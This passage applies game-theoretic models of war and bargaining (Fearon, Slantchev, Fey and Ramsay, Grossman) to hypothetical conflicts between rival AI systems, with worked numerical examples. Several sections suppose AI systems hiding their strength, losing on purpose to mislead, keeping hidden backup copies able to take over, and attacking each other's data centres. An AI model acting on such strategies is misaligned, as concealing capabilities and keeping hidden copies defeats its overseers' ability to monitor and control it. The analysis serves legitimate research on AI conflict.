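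Fearon's explanation combines private information with a commitment problem. In his model, a government faces a rebel group that is either strong and impossible to eliminate, or weak and at risk of elimination in each period of fighting. The government makes an offer in every period but cannot commit to repeating it in the next. If a weak group accepts an offer that a strong group would refuse, it reveals its weakness, and the government cuts the group's share from then on. Economists call this a ratchet effect.

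If the government offered a weak group a payment at the start large enough to make up for all the later cuts, a strong group would also accept it, keep the money and go back to war. When both sides care enough about the future, no offer attracts only a weak group. The government must either make an offer good enough for a strong group or learn which type it faces by fighting.

Suppose the government thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the group is weak, so the odds are four to one. A weak group has a 10 per cent chance of elimination each month, and the government will make the generous offer once it thinks the two types are equally likely. Each month that the group survives multiplies the odds that it is weak by 0.9. The odds fall below one to one after 14 months, so if the group survives, the two sides fight for more than a year before the government offers enough to satisfy a strong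 group and the war ends.

In Fearon's model, a small amount of doubt about a group's strength is enough to cause a long war. If the government knew that the group was weak, there would be no fighting, because the group would accept a small share. But if the government thinks there is even a slight chance that the group is strong, a weak group has a reason to fight on in the hope of a better offer, and the government cannot find out by negotiating that it is weak. The expected length of the war then jumps from zero to roughly the time it takes to eliminate a weak group.

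Hidden strength alone would not keep this war going. If the government could commit to its offers, the fighting would shrink towards nothing as the offers came faster. Without commitment, faster offers do not help, because the government can also go back on its word sooner, so a weak group gains less from accepting a good deal. Two AI systems that negotiated thousands of times a second would be close to the extreme of instant offers, but their speed would not shorten the war if neither could bind itself to a deal.

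### Limited clashes between AI rivals

A clash between two AI systems, A and B, could be small. A might try to break into one of B's data centres, fail, and conclude that B's defences are better than it had thought. Both sides would keep most of their hardware, and they could settle soon afterwards if each could trust the other to keep the agreement. If A's attack instead succeeded quickly, B might realise that A had a method of attack B did not know about.

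Such a clash would be less informative than a battle in Slantchev's model, where the chance of winning a battle stays the same throughout the war. Once A has exploited a flaw in B's software, B can repair it, so A's success in the first attack might be a poor guide to its chances in the next. A could have found dozens of similar flaws or no others, and B would not know which.

A side can also lose on purpose. Slantchev treats the results of battles as evidence that neither side can manipulate, which is reasonable for an army that is losing soldiers and territory. But an AI rival fighting over a data centre it could spare might hold back its best tools to keep them secret, so a defeat would not show that it was weak. Its opponent might become overconfident and offer less next time.

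The first clash may also eliminate one side, so that there is no second. Suppose that, in Fearon's model of long wars, each month of fighting eliminates a weak group with probability 0.9 instead of 0.1. If the group survives the first month, the probability that it is weak drops from 80 per cent to about 29 per cent, which is enough for the government to make the generous offer. But a weak group would probably have been eliminated before receiving any offer.

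An attack that shut down all of a rival's processors would probably decide the war. If the first attack is likely to be decisive, A and B are back in the one-offer model, where war is a single gamble and anything they learn from it comes too late to prevent the loss. Rivals with a large advantage from striking first would also have little reason to begin with a limited clash, because it would warn the other side.

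## Why rivals bluff or hide instead of telling the truth

In the one-offer example, A risks war only because it does not know whether B is weak or strong. B knows and could easily tell A, so Fearon asks why one side cannot simply ask the other. In 1914, for instance, German leaders could have asked Britain and Russia what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia.

B wants a good deal as well as peace. If A believed whatever B said, a weak B could claim to be strong and get 0.6 instead of 0.3. A strong B would make the same claim, so A would learn nothing from it. Game theorists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and nobody can check it.

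### Why A learns nothing by asking

Fearon proves this for his version of the model, in which A seizes a share of the prize and only B knows B's cost of war. Before A acts, B can announce anything about what it would fight for, and the announcement doesn't directly affect either side's payoff.

Suppose that A would take a share of 0.55 after one announcement and 0.65 after another. A would never take a share that was certain to cause war, because it could do better by taking *p*, its chance of winning, which B would always accept. So at least one type of B must make the announcement that leads to 0.65 and then let A take it. But that type would lose less by making the other announcement, so it would switch. A therefore cannot respond differently to different announcements.

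A must take the same share whatever B announces. If that share is A's best choice after every announcement, it is also A's best choice given what A believed before the announcement, so letting B speak doesn't change the risk of war. In the earlier example where A's best choice was to take 0.65, B fights with probability 0.375 whether or not it can make an announcement first.

The proof assumes that A does not choose its share at random. Fearon suspected that the result holds without this assumption but could not prove it. He also mentioned exceptions. Rivals who expect to meet often in similar disputes may tell the truth to protect their reputations, and in some kinds of bargaining, words alone can show that a side is willing to negotiate seriously.

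Free statements can also be informative when two issues are in dispute. Trager (2010), in *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy*, models states bargaining in this situation and finds that costless signals of resolve can greatly change what the other side believes and does. Suppose A and B dispute a data centre and a power station. If B says it would fight for the data centre but not for the power station, it invites A to take the power station. B would not want to say this if it cared more about the power station, so A has some reason to believe it. AI rivals would probably dispute many things at once, and might be able to tell each other which ones matter most to them. It would still be hard for either to convince the other that it was strong.

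### Resolve in 1914 and strength in 1904

Fearon uses the crisis of July 1914 to show how the incentive to bluff can make true statements useless. German leaders had secretly endorsed Austria's plans to crush Serbia. On 21 July, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia. Russia would have given the same warning even if it had intended to back down, so the warning had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state, Jagow, had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg."

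The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, also had reason to hide how strongly Germany supported Austria. He thought that if people knew, Germany would look like the aggressor. He could then lose the support of the Social Democrats at home, and British opinion could turn against Germany. He therefore avoided asking Britain directly what it would do in a war, and pretended to go along with British proposals for a mediation conference. The British foreign secretary, Grey, may not have realised until about 29 July that Germany needed a stronger warning. By then it was harder for Austria and Germany to back down.

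The 1904 war between Russia and Japan involved hidden strength. Russian leaders were nearly certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side even odds. If near-certainty means a 90% chance, the two estimates add up to 140%, so no deal could satisfy both sides unless their combined losses from war would be at least 40% of the prize's value.

Russia's leaders saw war with Japan as a costly diversion from more important regions and did not want it. But they refused to make any real compromise over Korea or Manchuria in the 1903 negotiations because they believed Japan was too weak to attack and would have to settle for less. Most European observers also expected Russia to win. The main exception was Britain, which had recently become Japan's ally and knew its army better.

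Japan would have gained if Russia had known how good the Japanese army was, but Fearon gives two reasons why Japan could not tell Russia. Russia would have had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of its troops. Japan could have made those claims more convincing by explaining how it planned to win, but this would have helped Russia prepare and made a Japanese victory less likely.

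Before the Russo-Japanese War, Russia had to doubt Japan's claims about its strength because a weaker Japan would have exaggerated, and Japan kept its plans secret because they depended on surprise. Exaggeration helps only if the rival believes it and makes concessions. Hiding strength helps if the rival fights badly as a result, but it may also mean accepting a worse deal. Fearon wrote in 1995 that nobody had yet worked out the theory of concealment.

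### Feigned weakness

A state may hide its strength even when showing it might deter a rival, as China did in the Korean War. In the autumn of 1950, American leaders had to decide whether to advance into North Korea. China wanted to stop them, but instead of building up troops visibly, it secretly moved more than 300,000 soldiers into North Korea, marching them by night and hiding them from aircraft by day. In late November, the American command estimated that there were at most about 70,000, launched an offensive, and met a mass counterattack.

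In *Feigning Weakness*, Slantchev (2010) argues that a strong side in a crisis has contradictory incentives. It wants to look strong to get a good deal, but if there is going to be a war, it wants to look weak so that its opponent does not prepare.

The following example uses his model. B knows whether it is weak or strong, and makes a single demand. A either accepts the demand or goes to war, which costs each side 0.05. Before fighting, A can spend another 0.1 on improving its defences. B's chance of winning depends on its type and on whether A has prepared:

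| | A does not prepare | A prepares |
|---|---|---|
| Weak B | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Strong B | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Preparing is worth the money only against a strong B, so A prepares if it thinks the probability that B is strong exceeds one-third. Suppose A starts with a probability of one-half.

In one equilibrium, a weak B demands 0.45. A strong B demands 0.75 half the time and pretends to be weak by demanding 0.45 the other half. A refuses a demand of 0.75 three-quarters of the time, and because that demand reveals that B is strong, A prepares whenever it refuses. After a demand of 0.45, A thinks there is a one-third chance that B is strong. It refuses half the time, and when it does, it fights unprepared.

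A strong B expects 0.6 from either demand. The high demand gives it 0.75 if A accepts and 0.55 if A fights. The low demand gives it 0.45 if A accepts and 0.75 if A fights unprepared, so a strong B that pretends to be weak hopes A will refuse.

Slantchev finds that a strong B pretends to be weak less often when surprise is worth more. When A has more to lose by being unprepared, it prepares even if it thinks B is probably weak, so pretending is less useful.

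A rival that displays no strength may therefore be strong. Hiding strength can also mislead the side that does it. B would normally treat A's confidence as a sign that A is stronger than it seemed. If B has deliberately made A overconfident, B can't draw that conclusion and may miss real evidence of A's strength.

In Slantchev's model, a strong side has no free way to prove its strength. Lindsey (2015) finds in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* that rivals may hide their capabilities even if they could prove them for free. In his model, one side knows how good its secret plan of attack is, and can prove this beyond doubt and then settle peacefully. If war is not too damaging, it may prefer to keep the secret and fight, because an opponent that does not know the plan may defend against the wrong attack.

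By 1944, the Allies had secretly built mobile harbours, which allowed them to supply an invasion of Normandy without capturing a port. If Germany had known about them, it would have moved its defences. In 1945, American officials considered demonstrating the atomic bomb to Japan instead of using it by surprise. They rejected the idea partly because Japan could have responded by moving American prisoners near the likely targets.

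Weak sides also gain from secrecy in Lindsey's model, because an opponent that overestimates them may waste resources guarding against attacks they could never make. War can therefore happen because one side overestimates the other. This is impossible in the simple one-offer model, where overestimating B's strength only makes A more generous. In Lindsey's model, B's willingness to fight doesn't prove that it is strong, since both weak and strong types fight.

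### Uncertainty that rivals create themselves

In the cases so far, one side has had private information from the start. The political scientists Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori argued in 2008 that rivals with no private information would create some by arming in secret, even though this risks war.

The one-offer example can show why. Suppose that B starts out weak, and both sides know it. B can become strong by spending 0.1 on an attack tool, and A cannot see whether it has. As before, a weak B accepts 0.3 and a strong B accepts nothing less than 0.6.

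If A were sure that B had built the tool, it would offer 0.6, and B could save 0.1 by not building it and still receive 0.6. If A were sure that B had not built the tool, it would offer 0.3, and B would do better to build it and fight, for 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Neither belief can last, so in the only stable outcome both sides choose at random. B builds the tool with probability 0.6, and A makes the higher offer with probability two-thirds. War happens when B has built the tool and A makes the lower offer, which is 20 per cent of the time.

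If B could prove that it had built the tool, it would always build it, A would always offer 0.6, and there would be no war. According to Lindsey, Meirowitz and Sartori also find that states avoid war when they can reveal their capabilities perfectly.

A rival that knows it is being watched may decide not to arm. *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War* summarises Monteiro's work with Alexandre Debs on military investments large enough to provoke a preventive war. If a state's rival can see such an investment perfectly, the state expects an attack and does not invest, so there is no war. A preventive war over such an investment therefore requires the rival to be unsure whether it is happening. Between AI rivals, this uncertainty would mostly concern software, which is harder to observe than data centres.

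Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues (2013), in *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization*, point out that the risk of war discourages states from entering disputes, so an institution that lowers this risk may lead more states to arm and make demands.

### Costly signals and the risk they bring

To be believed, a strong rival needs a costly signal, which is an act that a weaker or less resolved rival would be unwilling to copy. Fearon lists several that states use, including building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliance treaties, and making public threats that would embarrass a leader who failed to carry them out. An act that requires a sacrifice is informative only if a weaker side would not want to make the same sacrifice.

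In the version of the one-offer example where B makes the only demand and A thinks B is equally likely to be strong or weak, both types can demand 0.65 and get it without a war. If A knew B's type, it would let a strong B have 0.8 but a weak B only 0.5, so a strong B would gain by proving its strength.

Suppose B tries to prove it is strong by destroying some of its own processors. A weak B would do the same unless the loss was at least 0.3, the difference between the 0.8 B gets by appearing strong and the 0.5 it gets by appearing weak. But a strong B that lost 0.3 would be left with 0.5, no more than if it had said it was weak. Destroying hardware is a poor signal here because both types lose the same amount.

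A risk of war hurts a weak B more than a strong B, because a weak B expects only 0.3 from fighting and a strong B expects 0.6. Suppose that A refuses a demand of 0.8 with probability 0.6. A weak B then expects 0.5 from making this demand, so it has no reason to bluff. A strong B expects 0.68, slightly more than the 0.65 it would get by making the demand that a weak B makes.

If both types of B demand 0.65, there is no risk of war. If only a strong B demands 0.8, the demand reveals B's type, but it leads to war 30 per cent of the time. Learning B's type does not help A, which expects 0.35 in both cases. Compared with the first case, the strong B gains 0.03 and the weak B loses 0.15. Fearon argues more generally that a rational state may choose to run a real risk of war to show that it would fight for a better deal.

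A strong side does not always have to run a higher risk of war to get a better deal. Slantchev has modelled mobilisation, which is expensive and makes a side more likely to win a war. The expense discourages weak sides from bluffing, and the added strength gives the opponent another reason to concede.

Sometimes states fight to send a signal. Fearon suggests that a rising state may seek a war to show that it is stronger than others realise, and that a small state may fight a war it expects to lose so that others will think twice before trying to conquer it. He gives Finland's resistance to the Soviet Union as an example.

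### What AI rivals could afford to show

Some displays would be hard for a weaker AI system to copy but would leave a stronger one almost as strong as before. If B's strength comes from having more processors, it could finish in a day a calculation that would take a weaker system a month. B would still have the processors afterwards, and seeing them at work would do little to help A counter them. Such a display would reveal less about B's skill in a fight, and a weak B might rent extra processors for the day.

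Showing off an attack tool can use it up. Suppose a strong B knows of ten flaws in A's software and a weak B knows of one. B could prove it has found a flaw by using it to leave a harmless message inside A's systems. But a weak B could do this too, so a strong B would have to use two flaws to prove its strength. A would then repair both, leaving B with eight. If a strong B knew of only two flaws, proving its strength would leave it with none.

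Stolen passwords, and hidden copies of a system that could take over if the main one were destroyed, are also valuable only while the rival doesn't know about them. An AI system whose strength consists mostly of such secrets would have good reason to stay quiet or pretend to be weak. A rival with a large and varied set of attack tools could reveal a few without losing much of its strength.

Public threats might be a weaker signal from AI systems than from governments. Fearon notes that leaders who back down suffer politically at home only because they answer to a public. An AI system with no public could still stake its reputation on a threat, but only if other systems were watching and it expected to deal with them later.

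### Signals of restraint

A rival may also want to show that it will not use its strength. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could convince other states that it would not threaten their survival if advanced AI gave it an overwhelming advantage. If it failed to convince them, they might attack first to stop it from gaining that advantage.

A weak side may copy a signal of strength, and an aggressive state may fake a signal of restraint by acting peacefully until it has the advantage and then breaking its promises. A public promise is therefore credible only if an aggressive state would lose more by breaking it than it could gain from using the advantage. Patell and Guest think that the gains might look enormous, so the usual damage to a state's reputation may not deter it.

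Unlike a signal of strength, which only has to be true now, a signal of restraint has to remain true after the balance of power changes. Patell and Guest add that a state's intentions may also change if new leaders take over or existing ones change their minds. An AI system's goals could similarly change if its developers retrained it or replaced it with a new version.

Uncertainty can make it easier for the United States to convince other states of its restraint. Those states may doubt that an overwhelming advantage is possible, that the United States would get it, or that it would be used against them. They might then need only a little reassurance to decide against an attack, and if they expect to catch up, that reassurance may not have to last forever.

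Patell and Guest also consider foreclosure guarantees, actions that would make it very difficult or impossible for the United States to threaten another state's survival later. If A and B were rival AI systems, A could promise not to use a new attack tool and still use it, so the promise alone would do little to reassure B. Deleting the tool would be more convincing, but only if B could be sure that A had not kept a copy.

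## Whether any negotiating procedure can guarantee peace

The risk of war in these models depends on the bargaining procedure as well as the rivals. In the one-offer example, A and B fight half the time if A makes the offer, but need not fight at all if B makes the demand. Perhaps a better procedure, such as a long exchange of messages, mediation, or a protocol that the two AI systems design, could always prevent war.

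In 2011, Fey and Ramsay answered this question for every negotiating procedure at once. A general answer is useful because a crisis has no fixed rules about who may make proposals, whether a mediator takes part, or whether a side may attack just after its opponent has accepted its terms.

Whether any negotiating procedure can guarantee peace depends on what the rivals are hiding. If they hide only how much war would harm them, some procedures always keep the peace. If they hide their strength and war would do little enough harm, every procedure carries some risk of war.

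### The revelation principle

A procedure here means any set of rules that ends in either a war or a division of the whole prize. Fey and Ramsay study all such procedures together using the revelation principle, a theorem the economist Roger Myerson proved in 1979.

Suppose A and B are playing some complicated procedure, and each has a best way to play that depends on its type, meaning whether it is weak or strong. Now let each report its type to a clerk, who plays as that type would have played. A weak A could gain by telling its clerk that it is strong only if it could have gained in the original procedure by acting like a strong A. In equilibrium it could not, so it tells the truth. The result is the same as before, but A and B now only report their types.

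An arrangement in which each side reports its type is incentive compatible if no type gains by reporting itself as another. By the revelation principle, such an arrangement can match the result of any equilibrium of any negotiating procedure. So if no incentive-compatible arrangement always keeps the peace, no procedure does.

Fey and Ramsay illustrate this with a short crisis. B holds the whole prize, and A can challenge it. B then gives in or resists, and if B resists, A backs down or fights. Suppose that the odds are even and that war costs each side 0.1 with probability 0.8, or 0.8 with probability 0.2. In one equilibrium, A always challenges, B resists only if its cost is low, and A then fights only if its own cost is low. The equivalent arrangement is this:

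| | B reports a low cost | B reports a high cost |
|---|---|---|
| A reports a low cost | War | A gets the prize |
| A reports a high cost | B keeps the prize | A gets the prize |

A low-cost A expects 0.52 if it tells the truth and 0.2 if it lies. A high-cost A expects 0.2 if it tells the truth and −0.04 if it lies, because claiming a low cost would probably lead to a war that is too costly for it. B also does best by telling the truth.

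### The option of war

Fey and Ramsay also require that agreements be voluntary. Each side must have some action that leads, whatever its opponent does, either to war or to a settlement worth at least as much to it as war. Most economic work on such procedures assumes that people agree to take part before they know the final terms, and that a court can hold them to the result. A and B have no court, so either can fight after seeing the terms.

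A may also infer from a generous offer that B is weak, and take this into account when it decides whether to fight. A peaceful settlement must therefore give each side at least what it expects to get from war, given everything it has inferred from the offer.

A procedure guarantees peace if it has an equilibrium in which no combination of types ever fights. In such an equilibrium, any given share is worth the same to a weak rival as to a strong one, and a weak rival can claim to be strong without risking a fight. If strong types received more on average, weak types would copy them, so every type of a rival must expect the same share.

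### When rivals hide only their costs

Fey and Ramsay prove that when both sides know the odds of victory and each hides only its own cost of war, a procedure with voluntary agreements can guarantee peace, however high or low the costs are. An arbitrator could propose that each side receive a share equal to its chance of winning. War would give each side the same amount on average, minus its cost, so neither gains by refusing.

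For example, suppose each side has an even chance of winning, and its cost of fighting is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.3. War is worth 0.45 to a low-cost side and 0.2 to a high-cost one, so both sides always prefer an equal split, which is worth 0.5.

Other procedures can fail to prevent war between the same rivals. If A makes a single offer, a high-cost A offers 0.45, which B always accepts. A low-cost A offers only 0.2, because that gives it 0.625 on average, compared with 0.55 from offering 0.45. War follows whenever both sides have low costs, which is a quarter of the time.

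A always expects at least 0.55 when it makes the offer, so it prefers making the offer to accepting the arbitrator's equal split. The theorem shows that a peaceful procedure exists, but it doesn't show that both rivals would agree to use it. Fey and Ramsay leave the choice of procedure to later work.

They also show what a guarantee of peace requires. If each side's possible costs run all the way down to zero, then in any equilibrium that is always peaceful:

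- each side's average share equals its chance of winning, whatever its cost
- no other action would give it a larger average share
- no settlement gives it less than it would expect from war

Leventoğlu and Tarar conjectured that rivals who both hide their costs of war could settle peacefully at the known odds of winning, perhaps after some delay. Fey and Ramsay confirm this, but show that the agreement must come with the first offer.

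A rival that cares more about the prize therefore gains nothing from its greater resolve unless it runs some risk of war. Fey and Ramsay prove that two types of the same rival expect different payoffs if and only if there is some chance of war. In every procedure, even one without voluntary agreements, a rival with a lower cost of war does at least as well as one with a higher cost, and its risk of war is at least as great.

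### When rivals hide their strength

Fey and Ramsay use the 1973 Arab-Israeli War as an example of hidden strength. Egypt and Syria had little doubt that Israel would defend itself, but they did not know how well its army would cope with a surprise attack on two fronts.

In a simple example, two rivals are each equally likely to be weak or strong. Equals have even odds, and a strong rival beats a weak one with probability 0.9. War costs each side *c*, and both know this. Neither rival knows whether the other is weak or strong, so a strong rival puts its chance of winning at 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.7 and expects 0.7 − *c* from war. A weak rival expects 0.3 − *c*.

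If peace is certain, both types of A must expect the same share, and so must both types of B. A's share has to be at least 0.7 − *c*, or a strong A would fight. The same is true of B. The two shares add up to 1, so:

1 ≥ 2 × (0.7 − *c*), which means that *c* ≥ 0.2

If war costs each side at least 0.2 of the disputed prize, every type of rival will accept an equal split. If it costs each side 0.1, a strong rival will accept no less than 0.6, and no procedure can guarantee 0.6 to both sides.

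Giving a weak rival a smaller share of the prize does not guarantee peace, because a weak rival can claim to be strong. If equals split the prize evenly and a strong rival receives 0.7 against a weak one, a strong rival would expect 0.6, as it requires, and a weak one 0.4. But a weak rival that claimed to be strong would also expect 0.6, so both sides would always claim to be strong. Each would then receive 0.5, which is too little for a rival that really is strong.

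The general theorem is about rivals whose strength can take any value in a range. Fey and Ramsay assume that:

- both sides know both costs of war, c_A and c_B
- each side knows only its own strength, which says nothing about the other's
- more strength never lowers a side's chance of winning, and strength makes a difference to the odds in at least some cases

The strongest possible A has some chance of winning against a B of unknown strength, and the strongest possible B has some chance of winning against an A of unknown strength. These two chances add up to more than 1, and the excess is the critical value. In the example, it is 0.7 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.4. If c_A + c_B is below the critical value, no procedure with voluntary agreements guarantees peace. Otherwise, at least one does.

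The theorem also explains why, in the one-offer example, letting B make the demand could guarantee peace only if the probability that B is strong was at least one-third. Below one-third, the critical value is greater than the combined cost of war, 0.2, so no other procedure could have guaranteed peace either.

Even when war is costly enough for one negotiating procedure to guarantee peace, another may fail. Suppose A's chance of winning is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7, and only B knows the exact value. Some procedure can guarantee peace if the combined cost of war is at least 0.2. If A makes a single offer, peace is guaranteed only if the combined cost is at least 0.4.

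### How much war is unavoidable

When war is too cheap, the theorem establishes only that the risk of war is above zero, not how large it is. Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015), in *Mediation and Peace*, calculate the lowest possible risk for rivals like those in the example, who are either weak or strong. Applied to the example, their results give:

| Cost of war to each side | What a strong rival expects from war | Lowest possible chance of war |
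|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.65 | 67% |
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 50% |
| 0.15 | 0.55 | 20% |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 0% |

The unavoidable risk of war can also be very small. Suppose war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1 but only one rival in a hundred is strong. A strong rival is almost sure that its opponent is weak and expects about 0.8 from war, so the conditions for guaranteeing peace are even further from being met. But strong rivals are so rare that the best procedure leads to war only about 1.5 per cent of the time.

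To reach the lowest risk, a mediator talks to each side in private, recommends a split, and sometimes gives up and lets the two fight. When war costs 0.15, the mediator does the following:

- if both sides report that they are weak, it recommends an equal split
- if one reports that it is strong and the other that it is weak, it recommends 0.75 for the strong side 88 per cent of the time, and an equal split otherwise
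- if both report that they are strong, it recommends an equal split 20 per cent of the time and gives up otherwise

A weak rival has no reason to exaggerate its strength, because two rivals that both claim to be strong usually end up fighting. A strong rival offered an equal split cannot tell whether its opponent is weak or strong, but it puts the chance that the opponent is weak at 37.5 per cent. It therefore expects exactly 0.5 from war, the same as it gets from the split, and accepts.

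If the two sides instead told each other whether they were strong or weak, a strong rival that heard its opponent admit it was weak would refuse an equal split. When both sides tell the truth in such talks, the lowest chance of war is about 23 per cent instead of 20. Hörner and colleagues find that a mediator who can only make recommendations does as well as an arbitrator who can enforce a decision.

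The mediator has to be willing to walk away from two strong rivals, even though it would be tempted to suggest an equal split that both would accept. If it always did so, weak rivals would exaggerate their strength. Hörner and colleagues acknowledge that mediation may be no better than direct talks if the mediator cannot commit to quitting. Software that both AI rivals could inspect might be easier to hold to such a rule than a human diplomat.

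### The comparison with trade

Fey and Ramsay build on a theorem about trade that the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983. A seller owns something that a buyer may want, and each knows only how much they value it themselves. If the possible values overlap, neither can be sure that a sale would benefit both. In that case, no voluntary procedure can ensure that they trade whenever the buyer values the item more, unless an outsider contributes money.

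If the seller's value is somewhere between $1 and $5 and the buyer's is between $6 and $10, both know they should trade, and a fixed price of $5.50 always works. If the seller's value could be as high as $8 and the buyer's as low as $3, no fixed price works every time. A buyer who would pay $5 and a seller who would accept $2 should trade, but a price of $5.50 prevents it. If they haggle instead, each has a reason to misstate what the item is worth to them. Fey and Ramsay note that in this kind of trade, a procedure can guarantee the right outcome exactly when both sides know they would gain from trading.

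Two rivals always know that they would gain from peace. If they hide only their costs, an equal split always keeps the peace, just as the fixed price of $5.50 always produced a trade. If they hide their strength, there may be no procedure that always keeps the peace, because what war is worth to A then depends on something only B knows. For example, if war costs each side 0.1, the two can get only 0.8 between them by fighting. But two strong rivals expect 0.6 each, or 1.2 in total, because each thinks its opponent may well be weak.

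### Paying for peace

Fey and Ramsay show that a guarantee of peace becomes possible if an outsider adds at least the critical value minus the combined cost of war to the amount being divided. In the example, if war costs each side 0.1, the outsider must add 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. The two sides then have 1.2 to divide, so each can have the 0.6 that a strong rival requires. The outsider has to withhold the money if there is a war, because money paid either way would not make peace more attractive.

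The subsidy can be nearly as large as the prize. Suppose the prize is worth 1, only one rival in a hundred is strong, a strong rival always beats a weak one, and war costs each side 0.005. A strong rival then puts its chance of winning at 0.995, so the critical value is 0.99 and the outsider must pay 0.98.

The outsider also has to pay every time, because it cannot tell which rivals would otherwise have fought. If war costs each side 0.1, the best procedure without a subsidy destroys 0.1 on average, which is half the size of the subsidy. Paying makes sense only if a war would also harm the outsider, as it might harm people who live near the data centres of two AI rivals.

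Fey and Ramsay (2009), in *Mechanism design goes to war*, consider whether an outsider could take away part of the prize, giving smaller settlements to rivals that claim to be strong, to discourage weak rivals from making the same claim. They prove that this never makes a guarantee of peace possible where there was none before, because a strong rival still needs as much as it expects from war and there is now less to share.

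### Which AI rivals might escape the theorem

The impossibility result applies only under certain conditions, which some AI systems might not meet. One is that neither side can check the other's claims about its strength. If a strong rival could prove its strength, a weak one could no longer pass as strong.

The result also matters less for rivals that are nearly equal. Suppose a strong rival beats a weak one with probability 0.6 instead of 0.9. A strong rival then puts its chance of winning at 0.55, so an equal split guarantees peace as long as war costs each side at least 0.05. Two copies of the same model might be this close in strength.

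A and B meet the condition of voluntary agreement by definition, because no authority stands above them. Even an arbitrator that could enforce a settlement would not always help. In the example, a strong rival that expected 0.6 from war would refuse to submit to an arbitrator that offered an equal split. But if A and B could bind themselves before either had tested its own strength, each would expect 0.5 − *c* from war, and both would accept an equal split even if war cost almost nothing.

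Enforcement can do more when each side can infer something about the other's private information from its own. Fey and Ramsay (2009) suppose that each rival knows only what it expects to get from war. The two expectations always add up to less than the value of the prize, and every such pair is equally likely. If either side can still go to war after seeing the terms, a procedure that always avoids war and gives both sides reason to report truthfully would have to hand out at least four-thirds of the prize on average, which is impossible without a subsidy.

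Peace becomes possible if an outsider can hold both sides to the result once they have agreed to take part. Each side states what it expects from war and receives that amount. If the two claims add up to 1 (the whole prize) or more, at least one side has lied, and both pay a penalty of 1. A rival that expects 0.4 from war and claims 0.6 has a one-in-three chance of being caught. On average, it gets about 0.27, so it does better to tell the truth.

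The theorem also assumes a common prior. Without one, peace could be easier or harder to guarantee. If two strong AI systems both underestimated their chance of beating an unknown opponent, putting it at 0.55 instead of 0.7, an equal split would keep the peace as long as war cost each side at least 0.05. If training had made both overconfident and they put it at 0.8, war would have to cost each side at least 0.3.

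The theorem would still apply if the rivals could negotiate during a war. Fey and Ramsay report that their main results hold even if a battle can be indecisive and lead to more talks or more fighting.

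## Proving strength instead of claiming it

Fey and Ramsay's theorem on hidden strength would not apply to rivals that could prove how strong they are. Economists call such proof verifiable disclosure. A side may withhold some or all of its private information, but whatever it reveals has to be true. Two economists argued in 1981 that where proof is possible, those with private information will often reveal it without being forced to.

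### Why silence would suggest weakness

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller of boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows the exact number and may say nothing, but cannot lie. A buyer who hears nothing should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said there were at least three. Likewise, "at least six" must mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. The seller therefore does best to give the true number.

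The same reasoning can apply to strength. Suppose that B's chance of beating A is 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, each equally likely, and that war costs each side 0.2. The rivals settle by giving B a share equal to A's estimate of B's chance of winning. If no type proves its strength, that estimate is 0.5. The strongest type can get 0.7 by proving its strength, so it does. A silent B must then have a chance of 0.3 or 0.5, so A's estimate for it falls to 0.4. Now the middle type also gains by proving its strength, which leaves only the weakest type silent. A learns B's type in every case and there is no war. Economists call this process unravelling.

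Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who knows many facts about a product and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. The buyer suspects that anything the salesman withholds is unfavourable, so the salesman does best to disclose everything that matters.

Grossman's argument covers only claims that someone can easily check. A diamond seller can guarantee a stone's weight and take it back if an independent expert finds it lighter, but a patient can't check a doctor's claim to be the best in the world. The seller's guarantee also depends on someone who can enforce it after the sale. A and B have no such authority above them, so B would have to prove its strength before the deal.

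### Where unravelling stops

*From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) lists three conditions from earlier economic research under which private information can stay hidden: proof is costly, the other side doesn't know whether proof was possible, or the other side is too naive to draw conclusions from silence. Naivety seems the least likely of these between capable AI systems.

Suppose that proving its strength lowers B's payoff by 0.15 in the example with three types. The strongest type still proves its strength, because it then gets 0.55, more than the 0.5 it can expect from war. The middle type would get 0.35 by proving its strength but gets 0.4 by staying silent, so A cannot tell it from the weakest type. An AI system faces this kind of loss if it can prove its strength only by using up an attack tool.

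Now suppose that proof is free but B can prove its strength only half the time, and A cannot tell whether it can. The two stronger types use proof when they have it. A silent B might be weak, or strong but unable to show it, so A's estimate for a silent B is 0.45. The weakest type gets 0.45 instead of 0.3. The strongest type expects 0.5 from war, so when it has no proof it refuses 0.45 and fights. War therefore breaks out one time in six.

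Milgrom's result also requires that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." That may be hard to verify when an AI system can test itself in private. B could run attacks against a replica of A's defences and show A the recordings of 20 that succeeded. Every recording could be genuine, but 20 successes in 25 attempts would show much more strength than 20 in 1,000. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts, and finds an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the most favourable ones.

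B could try to avoid the problem by announcing one test in advance and publishing the result whatever it is. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, study an experimenter who does this but can then run more experiments in secret and publish only some of the results. This experimenter does worse than one known to run only the announced test if the audience is unsure enough about how many extra experiments are possible and the experimenter could gain by choosing among the results. An AI system could run another thousand trials with little effort, so its rival would have good reason to be unsure how many extra trials are possible.

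### A strong rival with nothing to gain

In the one-offer example, a strong B has no reason to prove its strength, even if proof is free and complete. Proof would bring it an offer of 0.6, the same as it expects from war. A would keep all of the 0.2 that peace saves, raising A's payoff from 0.2 to 0.4. If giving proof lowered a strong B's payoff by even 0.01, it would rather stay silent and fight.

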